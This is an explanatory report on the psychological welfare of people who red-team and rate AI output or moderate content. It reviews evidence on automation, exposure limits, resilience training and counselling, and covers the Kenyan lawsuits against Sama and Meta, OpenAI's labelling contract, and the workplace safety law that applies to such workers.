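One model can write the prompts that provoke harmful output, so that red-teamers don't have to think like bigots, and another can judge the results. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) list three arguments for automated red-teaming, which are protection from distressing material, lower cost and greater scale. They worry that companies will pursue savings and scale in ways that harm workers.

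Automation can reduce total exposure to hateful content and still make the job worse. Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers, of which 200 are hateful, and ten raters read 1,000 each, seeing an average of 20 hateful answers. The developer then introduces an AI judge that flags 360 answers, including 180 of the hateful ones, and keeps one rater to check them. Total exposure falls by only a tenth, from 200 hateful answers to 180, but the remaining rater sees nine times as many as before.

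Total exposure falls much further if the developer accepts some of the judge's verdicts without a human check. If those verdicts cover 120 of the hateful answers, the rater sees only 60. That is still three times her original number, and the answers left to her are the ones the judge classified with the least confidence. The 20 hateful answers the judge missed go unnoticed unless someone reads a sample of the unflagged answers. Exposure can rise again if the developer uses the time saved to test ten times as many answers.

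How much of the rating a developer can safely automate depends on the kind of content. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool caught most of the violent images, and 93 per cent of the images it flagged as violent were correctly flagged. A developer could label those images automatically, with some mistakes, and spare its raters from seeing most of the violence. For sexual images, 98 per cent of the tool's flags were correct, but it caught only 30 per cent of such images.

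Hateful images are much harder to filter, and OpenAI's and Amazon's tools missed nearly all of them. ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, caught 56 per cent, but only 22 per cent of the images it flagged were hateful. At those rates it would have flagged roughly 600 of the 1,500 images in the study and still missed about 100 hateful ones. ShieldGemma has no category for hate, so the researchers counted a flag in any category. Some of the flags on other images were probably still useful, since those images may have been violent or sexual.

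The researchers did not trust the tools to measure how much of the material was harmful, so eight people gave 6,000 ratings, an average of 750 each. These ratings covered only a sample. For the full collection, the researchers used flags from the more precise tools to estimate a minimum rate of harm. Automation therefore reduced the amount of material people had to view, but they still had to view some of it.

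Reports from social media also suggest that automated moderation handles some kinds of content better than others. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that Bluesky labels most posts with images or video very quickly, which the paper treats as a sign of automation. By contrast, *HateBuffer* cites a 2024 report from X in which 99.75 per cent of more than two million removals for hate speech required human moderators. The platforms, years and measures differ, and neither finding shows how much disturbing material each moderator saw. If AI developers follow the same pattern, raters will see less gore, and hateful text and memes will make up more of their work.

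*Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) likewise treats human moderators as indispensable, because the judgements can be subtle, mistakes have serious consequences, and content and policies keep changing. Better AI judges may reduce the need for humans to make the subtle judgements, but developers still need people to label the examples used to train and test those AI judges.

Fewer but harder cases are not clearly worse for the people who judge them. *HateBuffer* cites earlier work in which commercial moderators often preferred a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, which took more time and mental effort. Checking a machine's false alarms could be tedious without being distressing, since much of the material is harmless. The workers most at risk are probably those whose filters remove the harmless items but leave the disturbing ones.

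Automation may not protect workers if employers use the time it saves to demand faster work. Zhang and colleagues write that early automation in content moderation may have added to the pressure on moderators, who had to work faster without more support. They also warn that tools can wrongly flag harmless posts, for example about LGBTQ issues, which gives moderators more to check. They fear that the same will happen in red-teaming. They base this on earlier research and the experience of social media companies, and don't measure how much harmful content red-teamers see before and after automation.

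They would rather use automation to support red-teamers than to replace them. A model could produce variations on an expert's prompt, so she doesn't have to write every offensive version herself. Tools could also introduce new recruits to disturbing material in stages, from mild to severe. The workshop proposal *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) suggests libraries of scenarios and ready-made roles for red-teamers to play. Ready-made roles might reduce guilt, because red-teamers wouldn't have to invent the malicious characters themselves, but they would still have to read the model's replies.

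## Do exposure limits, preparation and psychological support work?

Researchers have tested only a few of these measures, and most of the tests found little or no benefit. The most promising measure is a guided game similar to Tetris. It nearly halved intrusive memories in one trial, but the players were volunteers who had watched distressing films. None of the tests involved red-teamers or people who rate AI output for a living.

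### Disclosure and consent

A warning before the task lets people who are likely to react badly stay away and gives everyone else a chance to prepare. The task designers whom Qian and colleagues interviewed differed widely on what counts as a warning. One told workers that the task might provoke "fear and depression", another mentioned only that it might contain sensitive or controversial material, and a third thought an accurate description of the task was enough.

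Designers who told workers less about disturbing content did so mainly to protect data quality. Some feared that a warning would prime people to look for offence, or put off the workers whose reactions they wanted. One academic, who studied bias in job advertisements, would use a warning only as a last resort in studies where it could distort the results. Another designer chose not to use Prolific's filter for people who had agreed to sensitive tasks, because the project needed workers who were sensitive to the material.

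Speed mattered too, since extra screening and disclosure can shrink the pool of workers and delay a project. One designer assumed crowd workers had already seen the worst of the internet. There was also little enforcement. One company had a policy on informing workers, but a designer there said "there would be no consequences" for ignoring it. Only one designer described a department that checked every task before it went live. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules on research with people.

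Other designers thought warnings improved the data. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. This is only one person's impression, but if it is typical, protecting workers harms the data less than many designers fear.

Qian and colleagues did not measure whether warnings reduce distress. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who believed a trigger warning would help them reported worse outcomes. That may only be because more sensitive people put more faith in warnings. The better argument for disclosure is consent, because people should know what they are agreeing to even if knowing doesn't make the material easier to read.

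### Screening applicants

Employers can also try to hire people who are less likely to be harmed. Torralba, Savio and colleagues (2023), in *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)*, developed a 67-question test for this purpose at the outsourcing firm TaskUs. It covers perseverance and adaptability, worry and lingering emotions, and how openly people express their feelings.

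The questions were tested on 4,839 applicants for content moderator jobs, nearly all in the Philippines. The scores agreed reasonably well with those from established questionnaires. Perseverance and adaptability correlated at 0.62 with resilience, and lingering emotions correlated at 0.66 with worry.

This suggests that the test measures roughly what it is meant to measure, but not that people with good scores cope better with the job. The applicants had not started work, and the researchers did not follow them afterwards. Torralba and colleagues wrote that someone would have to establish how well the test predicts outcomes before employers used it. Two years later, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reported that TaskUs used a screener to hire all its moderators, and cited only the 2023 study in support.

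Applicants may also answer differently when a job depends on their answers. TaskUs had assured the people in the study that their responses would not affect hiring, but real applicants have good reason to hide their worries.

Strict screening could also exclude the people whose judgement a developer needs. Someone who has experienced racist abuse may worry more about racist content but also understand it better. One designer in Qian and colleagues' study did no screening, so as not to lose the perspectives of marginalised people.

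### Resilience training

TaskUs also runs a resilience programme that its moderators attend during paid time in their shifts. Coaches and licensed mental health professionals use role play, games and discussion to teach them to calm themselves, manage their inner speech and respond flexibly to stress. Practising these skills beforehand is meant to help moderators recover faster from disturbing material.

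The company tested the first version over three months during the COVID-19 pandemic. McDonough and colleagues report that burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed stable, while resilience and the satisfaction people got from helping others fell slightly. Savio also co-authored that study. Neither Savio and colleagues nor McDonough and colleagues mention a control group in describing it.

Savio and colleagues then studied the second version with 311 moderators, using surveys over 18 months. All six authors worked for TaskUs, and the study had no control group. Only 131 people had results at all three stages, and their first and last surveys were about 11 months apart on average. The table shows their average scores.

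| Measure (possible range) | About 2 months into the job | About 8 months | About 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10 to 50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10 to 50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping (10 to 50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0 to 40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

The rise in secondary traumatic stress could easily be due to chance. The other three measures worsened by a small but statistically significant amount between the first and last surveys (d between 0.19 and 0.26).

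Savio and colleagues see the stable trauma scores as a sign that the programme may protect people, but that depends on how the moderators would have fared without it. Moderators at TaskUs had passed the company's screening, so they might have coped well anyway. The 180 people without a third result had started with slightly more secondary traumatic stress than those who stayed in the study (about 21.8 compared with 20.2). Some had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because they were struggling.

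The researchers argue that it would be unethical to deny moderators the programme to create a control group. But this assumes that the programme works, which is what a controlled trial would test. They suggest comparing two programmes instead, so that everyone gets some support. An employer could also introduce the programme at different sites in random order, and compare sites that had started with those still waiting.

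### Imagining a barrier

Journalists who handle traumatic footage sometimes begin with a ritual, such as imagining that they are putting on a raincoat or that bulletproof glass separates them from the screen. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could borrow such rituals. Imagining a barrier might make the material feel more distant, or it might help only because people expect it to.

McDonough and colleagues tested the imagined bulletproof glass with 202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, few of whom had worked as moderators. Everyone did much the same task as in the blurring experiments, judging 32 images, most of them disturbing. The researchers randomly chose 100 of them to imagine a very thick pane of glass in front of each image. They first described how the glass would look at their own desk, and they received three reminders during the task.

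The glass made no detectable difference to mood or anxiety. On a scale from 6 to 24, anxiety rose from 9.4 to 14.2 with the glass and from 9.1 to 14.3 without it. In the five minutes after the task, people had an average of 9.4 intrusions with the glass and 9.9 without.

However, the intrusions themselves were somewhat milder. On a seven-point scale, people who had imagined the glass rated theirs less vivid (4.8 versus 5.6) and less unwanted (5.8 versus 6.4). They also rated them slightly less distressing, but that difference could be due to chance.

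The glass may have had so little effect because it didn't make the images feel further away. People in both groups already felt distant from them, and one participant said they felt safe because it was all on a computer.

Forty of the 100 people said the glass had helped, but their anxiety rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the other 60. More anxious people may have been keener to believe it worked. As with blurring, workers' opinions are a poor guide to whether the method works.

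McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending the method, partly because it could give people a false sense of protection. Their advice is reasonable if an employer offers the method in place of other support. The experiment gives people who already find it useful little reason to stop.

Pendse and colleagues describe how war photographers prepare by talking to people who have seen similar material, then imagining themselves coping well. This preparation gives newcomers a more realistic idea of the work than a general warning does, but nobody appears to have tested it on red-teamers.

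### Daily caps and rotation

A daily cap limits how much disturbing material a person sees. In the meme project by Swain and colleagues, no rater received more than 50 memes a day. The team also held a daily 15-minute well-being session with online activities suggested by the World Health Organization.

The project's safety guidelines do not explain why the daily cap was 50 memes, and the cap allowed more exposure to toxic memes in the second stage than in the first. In the first stage, about 77 per cent of the memes turned out to be toxic, so a full day's batch contained about 39 toxic memes on average. The second stage included only memes that raters had already judged toxic, so a full batch contained 50. The cap also did not limit the total number of memes each rater saw. At 50 a day, each rater needed about 32 working days for the first stage and another 25 for the second.

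A cap of 50 also doesn't guarantee that people will feel well at the end of the day. In the bulletproof glass experiment, 32 images were enough to raise anxiety sharply, though they included dead bodies and so were probably worse than most memes. A cap that counts only items makes little sense, because 50 rude captions, 50 photographs of corpses and 50 ten-minute videos are very different workloads.

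To justify a specific exposure limit, researchers would need to randomly assign raters to different daily amounts of similar material and follow them for months. Until then, a developer could start with a low limit and adjust it, as the DeepMind team did with Sparrow when it raised its limits only if participants reported no ill effects. This doesn't identify a safe level, but it bases the limit on how people are doing.

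War photographers sometimes compare traumatic material to radiation, where the risk depends on the dose. Since nobody can measure the dose, they watch for their own warning signs. Pendse and colleagues describe a method in which people note how stress affects their behaviour, emotions, sense of purpose and body. One person might drink more, and another might cry easily or feel sick. A red-teamer could write down her usual signs and reduce her exposure when she notices them. Nobody seems to have tested this method on red-teamers, and it only helps if she is free to reduce her exposure.

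Rotation moves people between different kinds of work. Researchers who study social workers recommend varied caseloads to prevent compassion fatigue, and Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could alternate between red-teaming and ordinary security testing. Moving workers from hate speech to gore would vary their work but would not give them a rest from disturbing material.

Rotation also spreads the exposure if other people take over the disturbing work. This protects people if harm rises sharply above a certain level of exposure, because everyone may stay below it. If harm rises in proportion to exposure, rotation only divides the same total harm more fairly. The second Spence survey found hints of a threshold, but it measured how often moderators saw distressing content, not how much.

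### Breaks

Some researchers have tried to make breaks from the material more restorative. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, asked 387 people with moderation experience to judge 200 invented social media posts, with a 30-second break after every 20. During the breaks, one group saw pictures of baby animals, another saw pictures of beautiful landscapes, and a third saw no pictures.

The pictures used by Cook and colleagues did not have the intended effect, but accounts of the result differ. McDonough and colleagues write that the pictures increased stress and distress, while Savio and colleagues mention higher stress only among people with at least two years of experience. Cook and colleagues conclude that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the benefit. People who had moderated for longer had a worse experience.

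Cook and colleagues connect this to compassion fatigue. Science Focus' *Content moderators pay a psychological toll to keep social media clean* offers another explanation, that happy pictures make the next nasty post seem worse by contrast. Contrast should affect new and experienced moderators alike, so if only experienced moderators felt more stressed, compassion fatigue is the better explanation.

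Everyone in the experiment had breaks, so it can't show whether breaks help. The breaks were also only thirty seconds long, so the findings are little guide to the effect of half an hour away from the screen.

In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested six techniques with 280 crowd workers who reviewed footage of car crashes. Negative emotions rose significantly with blurring, greyscale, motivational text and motivational videos, but not with a cartoon filter or with positive videos shown between the crash clips.

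This is only modest evidence that positive videos help, because a rise that is not statistically significant can be almost as large as one that is. Seven people who later tried all six techniques liked the positive videos best, but found that the videos slowed the work and did not suit everyone's taste. Another nine people tried the two most successful techniques over three days. Three weeks later, they reported no significant changes in their daily lives or emotions.

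The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell why their results differed. Cook and colleagues used text and still pictures with experienced moderators, while Lee and colleagues used video with general crowd workers. A developer could try positive videos at little expense, but should let raters turn them off.

### The right to skip

Letting people skip an item or leave a task should help those who know what upsets them, but they may lose money by doing so. One of the designers in Qian and colleagues' study told workers that they could leave at any time without consequences, yet those who left early lost their pay. Someone 20 minutes into a half-hour task then has a financial reason to keep looking at material that distresses her. Paying for the time already worked would remove that pressure.

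Crowd platforms rate workers on quality and use the ratings to decide which tasks each worker can see. Workers may therefore avoid skipping items even when the task designer promises no penalty.

Feedback forms can also miss people who leave a task early. One platform showed its form only at the end of a task, so anyone who left because of the content never saw it. Another designer avoided this by showing a form whenever someone tried to leave.

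None of these studies compared people who could skip with people who couldn't, and neither did the Sparrow study, whose participants could all skip.

### De-roling and debriefing

Actors use de-roling to separate themselves from a character after a performance, for example by thinking of the character as another person or leaving the room where they played the part. Debriefing means talking with others about how the role felt. Pendse and colleagues think both could help red-teamers who feel guilty or worry that their skill at inventing abuse reveals something about them.

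Many red-teamers work from home, so they would need a digital version of the actor's separate room. They could play malicious users under an alias, on a separate computer profile, and log out at the end of each session. In group debriefings, they could discuss both how they made a model produce something cruel and how it felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers from different companies could meet too, since confidentiality agreements may cover the faults they found but not their feelings about them.

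De-roling could plausibly help red-teamers because it addresses the effects of playing a role, which moderators don't have to do. But it may do little about a disturbing image, which a red-teamer can still remember after logging out of her alias. Pendse and colleagues propose controlled trials of de-roling and debriefing but do not report any with red-teamers.

Trauma therapists sometimes find meaning in their work by seeing each case as part of a wider effort to help people who have suffered, and some war photographers see themselves as bearing witness on behalf of victims. Red-teamers could likewise think of themselves as exposing harm so that others can prevent it, or regard their mischief as a useful skill.

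The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that it is hard to reduce distress by reminding people why their work matters. The researchers used motivational messages to tell participants that they were making the world safer and would help to prevent car accidents, but negative emotions still rose. Participants who tried all the techniques found the messages annoying and repetitive. Telling a red-teamer about a specific safeguard that resulted from her work might be more convincing than a general message, though this too is untested in red-teaming.

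### A game against intrusive memories

Playing a game such as Tetris after a disturbing session might make intrusive memories less likely. The player first briefly recalls the distressing scene, then spends several minutes picturing and rotating blocks. In theory, the game and the memory compete for the same limited capacity to hold images in mind, which weakens the memory's sensory detail.

deBettencourt, Sakthivel and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma*, tested this with 100 healthy volunteers. All of them watched videos of traumatic events and then rested for ten minutes. Half played a block game for 15 minutes, and the other half listened to a podcast. A chatbot explained the procedure, which in earlier trials had required a trained person.

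Over the next week, the people who had played the game recorded an average of 11.6 intrusions, compared with 21.0 in the podcast group (d = 0.49). Imagining bulletproof glass made intrusions somewhat milder but not detectably less frequent. Three of the four authors worked for Ruby Neurotech, a company that could profit from such a product, and the fourth belongs to the group that developed the technique.

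The game made no difference to the number of intrusions people reported at the end of the session, about 50 in each group. The benefit appeared only in the week-long diary. The bulletproof glass and blurring experiments counted intrusions for only five minutes, so they could have missed a benefit that appeared later.

deBettencourt and colleagues also review trials with people who had experienced real trauma. In two of them, the technique reduced intrusions among healthcare staff with work-related trauma, who are closer to raters than film viewers are. Another trial, with PTSD patients, found no benefit.

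It is unclear how well the technique would suit a full-time rater. Someone who has watched a few videos can recall the worst scenes, but a rater may have seen hundreds of images and not know which ones will come back to them. The technique also targets visual memories, so it is less useful for someone upset by hateful text. Playing Tetris casually during a break leaves out the reminder and the instructions, so it may not have the same effect.

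### Counselling and peer support

Counselling offers people help before distress becomes an illness, or treatment if it already has. Support for raters and moderators ranges from a chat with a wellness coach to therapy for PTSD, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does. Established PTSD treatments usually take several sessions with a highly trained clinician.

Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators whose employers offered mental health services were less distressed, but those who used the services were no less distressed. Counselling may still help, because distressed people are more likely to seek it, which could hide any benefit. Employers that offer counselling may also be better employers in other ways, which could explain the lower distress among their moderators.

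Many workers avoid counsellors, although most AURA respondents had used the support they were offered. Some moderators feared that counsellors would report them to their employer, and others did not want to traumatise the counsellor by describing what they had seen. Some preferred not to think about work after leaving it.

Pendse and colleagues suggest several ways round these problems. Counsellors could be independent of the employer and explain what they keep confidential. Workers who don't want to describe the material could keep a journal or do other exercises instead. Companies could also pay current and former red-teamers to support their colleagues, since they already know what the work is like. This last suggestion fits the finding that moderators who talk to colleagues are less distressed, but nobody appears to have tested a formal peer programme for red-teamers.

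### Care after leaving

Support that depends on a contract can end when the contract does, although former moderators' symptoms may continue. The TaskUs study surveyed only current staff, so it can't show how workers fare after they leave. Pendse and colleagues propose a professional body like an actors' union, which could help red-teamers keep their health cover as they move between contracts.

A crowd worker's whole job may last less than an hour, so most of the care they need would have to come afterwards. One designer in Qian and colleagues' study gave workers a helpline and online resources, but few others offered any follow-up. Some looked for signs of distress in unfinished tasks or unusually short answers. Another had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers would exaggerate their complaints. A designer who did ask was surprised when one worker said the task had given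 him PTSD.

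## Who is responsible for raters' welfare?

The legal duty to protect a rater usually falls on the company that employs her, often an outsourcing firm. But the AI developer decides what she reads, and the price it pays limits what the firm can spend on her. Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have been trying since 2022 to make Meta share that responsibility. They have won the right to sue Meta there, but in November 2026 they were still waiting for a ruling on whether Meta owes them anything.

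### How duties get lost between companies

When a developer hires raters through a contractor, each company can hold the other responsible for their welfare. The developer can leave counselling to the contractor, and the contractor can blame the developer's targets when raters have no time to attend.

Even if a developer describes the material accurately to its contractor, the contractor may not pass that information on to applicants. Outsourcing firms in Africa tend not to warn applicants properly about the psychological risks, according to Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* (2026).

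A rater paid by the task loses income whenever she takes a break or sees a counsellor. In the survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66 per cent spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, but only 30 per cent said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. Only 23 per cent had health insurance through their employer, so most would have to pay for treatment some other way.

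Self-employed raters have even less protection. They generally get no sick pay, and a platform can stop sending them work without formally dismissing them. Raters who have worked for several platforms may also struggle to show which platform's material made them ill.

Confidentiality agreements can keep the problem hidden. The outsourcing firm Sama faces a lawsuit over an agreement that bars workers from disclosing anything about their jobs, even after the agreement ends. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes an exit form that also requires them to stay silent for five years. A worker who can't afford a lawyer may not know that a court might well allow them to talk to a doctor despite these terms, and may say nothing to a therapist for fear of being sued.

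### Sama's work for OpenAI

In the best-documented case, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that later became part of ChatGPT. About three dozen workers in Kenya worked in three teams, one for each subject. Much of the text seemed to come from the internet, so these workers were mostly reading human-written rather than AI-generated material.

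*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. The companies disputed much of what the workers told Perrigo.

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no productivity targets |
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama was responsible for pay |
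| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; Sama repeatedly refused one worker individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time | Understood that Sama offered individual counselling |
| Why the work ended early | Managers blamed press coverage of Sama's work for Facebook | OpenAI had asked for some illegal images | There had been a miscommunication about the images |

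The disagreement over workload matters because it affects whether workers could use the counselling. Seventy passages a shift would leave nearly eight minutes for each, while 250 would leave about two. Some passages were well over 1,000 words, and most people would need at least four minutes just to read one. Both accounts of the counselling could be partly true if Sama employed therapists but workers had no time to see them.

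OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this also had to cover buildings, benefits and the staff who checked the labels. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material, and that people with specific training would handle sensitive information. It called this its "previous understanding", which suggests that it had relied on Sama's assurances without checking with the workers.

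All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. But four anonymous interviews can't show how many of the team suffered, and Perrigo reports no clinical assessments.

The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. When Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, most of the team moved to work that didn't pay the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the work was how they provided for their families. Some would have preferred to keep working with the material rather than lose the income.

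The workers labelled text, while Sama separately collected a trial batch of 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Some later accounts confuse the two projects. Think Global Health, for example, describes the workers as screening sexually violent imagery. A billing document classified some of the images as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama said it ended the image project as soon as its staff raised concerns.

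### The Kenyan moderators' lawsuits

Sama also moderated Facebook posts for much of Africa, and this work led to two lawsuits against Meta. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, filed the first in May 2022. He accused Meta and Sama of human trafficking, providing inadequate mental health support and obstructing a trade union. After Sama announced in January 2023 that it would close its moderation centre, a group of moderators, now numbering 185, sued over their dismissal. They also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

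According to Muthoni, the moderators told the court that they earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in other countries. They also said they lacked proper medical cover, including dedicated psychiatrists. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health.

Meta's main defence has been that it has no base in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. According to Toussaint Nothias's 2026 overview of the cases, a labour court rejected this in 2023 and found that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. Other courts may not follow this reasoning, but it could matter to raters, who sometimes work in software that the developer owns.

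In June 2023 the court also ordered Facebook to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care while the case continued. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* accuses Sama and Meta of violating the court's interim orders, which also covered salaries and redundancies. But in December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. Settlement talks had already failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of using the talks to buy time.

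In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go ahead in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. A labour court judge was due to issue further rulings on 12 February 2026 but postponed them without setting a date, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Naftali Wambalo, one of the moderators, said the continued delay was compounding the psychological harm. The dispute was still unresolved in mid-November, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported new calls for compensation.

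#### The PTSD diagnoses

The case is best known for its medical evidence. In December 2024, newspapers reported that more than 140 of the moderators had severe PTSD. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who leads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, made the diagnoses, and the moderators' lawyers filed them as evidence of injury.

News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* gives a more cautious account. It reports that Kanyanya examined 140 of the moderators, and that many still showed signs of PTSD and major depression about a year after they stopped moderating. If both accounts are right, almost everyone he examined had PTSD. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that at least 40 people in the case were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication, and that some described broken marriages.

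These figures can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators, because everyone Kanyanya examined had joined the lawsuit. They had also lost their jobs, and many were migrants whose right to stay depended on their work. These pressures could have prolonged or worsened their symptoms, even if footage of killings caused the symptoms. The diagnoses may still be right, but a court will have to weigh all this, along with the fact that the moderators stand to gain from a diagnosis.

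Even if the moderators win in court, they may struggle to collect money from Sama. It announced more than 1,100 redundancies in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* notes that the company promised counselling to those affected. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was liquidating its assets by November. If Sama can't pay, any compensation will depend largely on whether Meta or Majorel is also liable.

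### The American settlement and newer lawsuits

Content moderators in the United States settled much sooner. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to end a lawsuit by moderators who had worked for its contractors. More than 11,000 people were eligible, so an equal share would have been less than $5,000 before legal fees. Each could claim at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis such as PTSD could claim more. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, and because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the work had made the moderators ill.

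Facebook also agreed to require its American contractors to offer counselling. This is a useful precedent for AI developers because it shows that a client can set welfare standards for people it doesn't employ. The Kenyan lawsuits are the first known challenge of this kind outside the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*.

Newer lawsuits involve people who train AI systems. In January 2025, contractors for the data company Scale AI sued it in a federal court in California. They said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological protection, and that the company had misled them about the job. The work they described is closer to red-teaming than to moderation. Scale said it warned people about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and gave them access to wellness programmes.

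In Kenya, 30 former Sama workers are seeking Sh3.6 billion (about $28 million) from Sama and Meta over work that included labelling material for Meta's AI. Muthoni reported the lawsuit in August 2026, three months before the news of Sama's liquidation. One worker, called MAE in the court papers, said his first tasks were all sexual, which was not in his job description. When he protested, Sama gave him a confidentiality agreement to sign. He said he later saw shootings and a strangling in footage from Meta's smart glasses, so the worst material he saw seems to have been real rather than AI-generated.

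Documents in the case also show how little time an employer may allow for recovery. One schedule for a seven-hour shift included 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. In January 2026 the shift increased to eight hours and 26 minutes, with a break of only 30 minutes. The workers want the court to declare their confidentiality agreements void, which would let them speak publicly about their working conditions.

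### What developers promise

OpenAI has said that outside red-teamers should be paid fairly, give informed consent and have access to mental health resources. This is more than many crowd workers get, but it is a statement of good practice that red-teamers can't easily enforce. "Access" could also mean a therapist who knows the work or just a link to a helpline.

Meta has said it requires outsourcing partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". That standard depends on what the rest of the industry does, so a contractor could meet it and still treat people badly.

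A developer could make such promises enforceable by writing them into its contracts. It could set a maximum workload, pay for counselling separately and give workers a way to complain directly to the developer. It could also pay for independent checks, including confidential interviews with workers. If OpenAI had done this in Kenya, it might have learned early whether workers were labelling 70 passages a shift or 250.

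These conditions would cost money, so a contractor that offered them on its own could lose business to a cheaper rival. Developers are better placed to insist on them, because every contractor bidding for the work would then face the same costs. However, a court may be more likely to consider a developer the workers' employer if it sets their hours and supervises their welfare, which gives developers a reason not to get involved.

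### What workers' groups want

Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography for an AI data company, then worked a second job sexting with strangers under invented identities. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he had stopped feeling anything when he saw a naked person, and that this had harmed his marriage.

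Asia's experience helps explain why the association campaigns on pay. A worker who needs two jobs can't easily turn down disturbing tasks, even if the contract allows it. Higher pay would make refusing easier, but a bonus tied to explicit material, like the one at Sama, could have the opposite effect.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity want American data workers to be free to organise and bargain without fear of breaking confidentiality agreements. They also want companies to treat data workers as skilled. Of the workers they surveyed, 87 per cent said they were regularly given tasks they were not adequately trained to do. More than half of those with a target time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. Hurried and untrained raters produce worse data, so developers have their own reason to listen.

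Organising can be risky. More than 150 moderators of content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union in Nairobi in May 2023, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination*. Lawyers for the Kenyan claimants allege that the companies ended Sama's contract to punish workers for organising and speaking up, while Meta and Sama called the job losses redundancies. For crowd workers, a more basic obstacle is that they may not know who else is doing the same task.

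The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, wants compensation for affected data workers, investigations of the companies and stricter regulation of outsourcing. Its proposals go further than the unions' demands for better conditions because they would also address harm already done.

### What the law requires

No law appears to exist specifically for people who rate AI output. General workplace safety law applies to many of them, but how much it protects them depends on where they live and whether they count as employees.

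In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or "serious physical harm". That wording makes the Act hard to apply to PTSD, and no federal standard specifically covers disturbing content. The Act protects employees, so it does little for freelance raters.

European Union law is broader. A 1989 directive makes employers responsible for health and safety in every aspect of work, including psychological risks, but it doesn't cover most self-employed people. The 2024 Platform Work Directive is meant to close part of this gap. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules under which a platform that directs and controls its workers is presumed to be their employer unless it proves otherwise. For workers with employee status, platforms must also assess the psychological risks of software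 that assigns and monitors work.

The directive could help a crowd worker whose platform punishes her for skipping tasks. But it covers risks from the software that assigns the tasks, not from the images in them. It also applies only to work in the EU, and an ordinary outsourcing office may not count as a platform.

Rules in most of Australia require businesses to manage psychological hazards, and official guidance lists exposure to traumatic material as one of them. The duty covers contractors as well as employees, and it applies to any business that directs or influences the work. An AI developer that wrote the instructions for Australian raters could therefore have a duty to protect them even if another company paid their wages.

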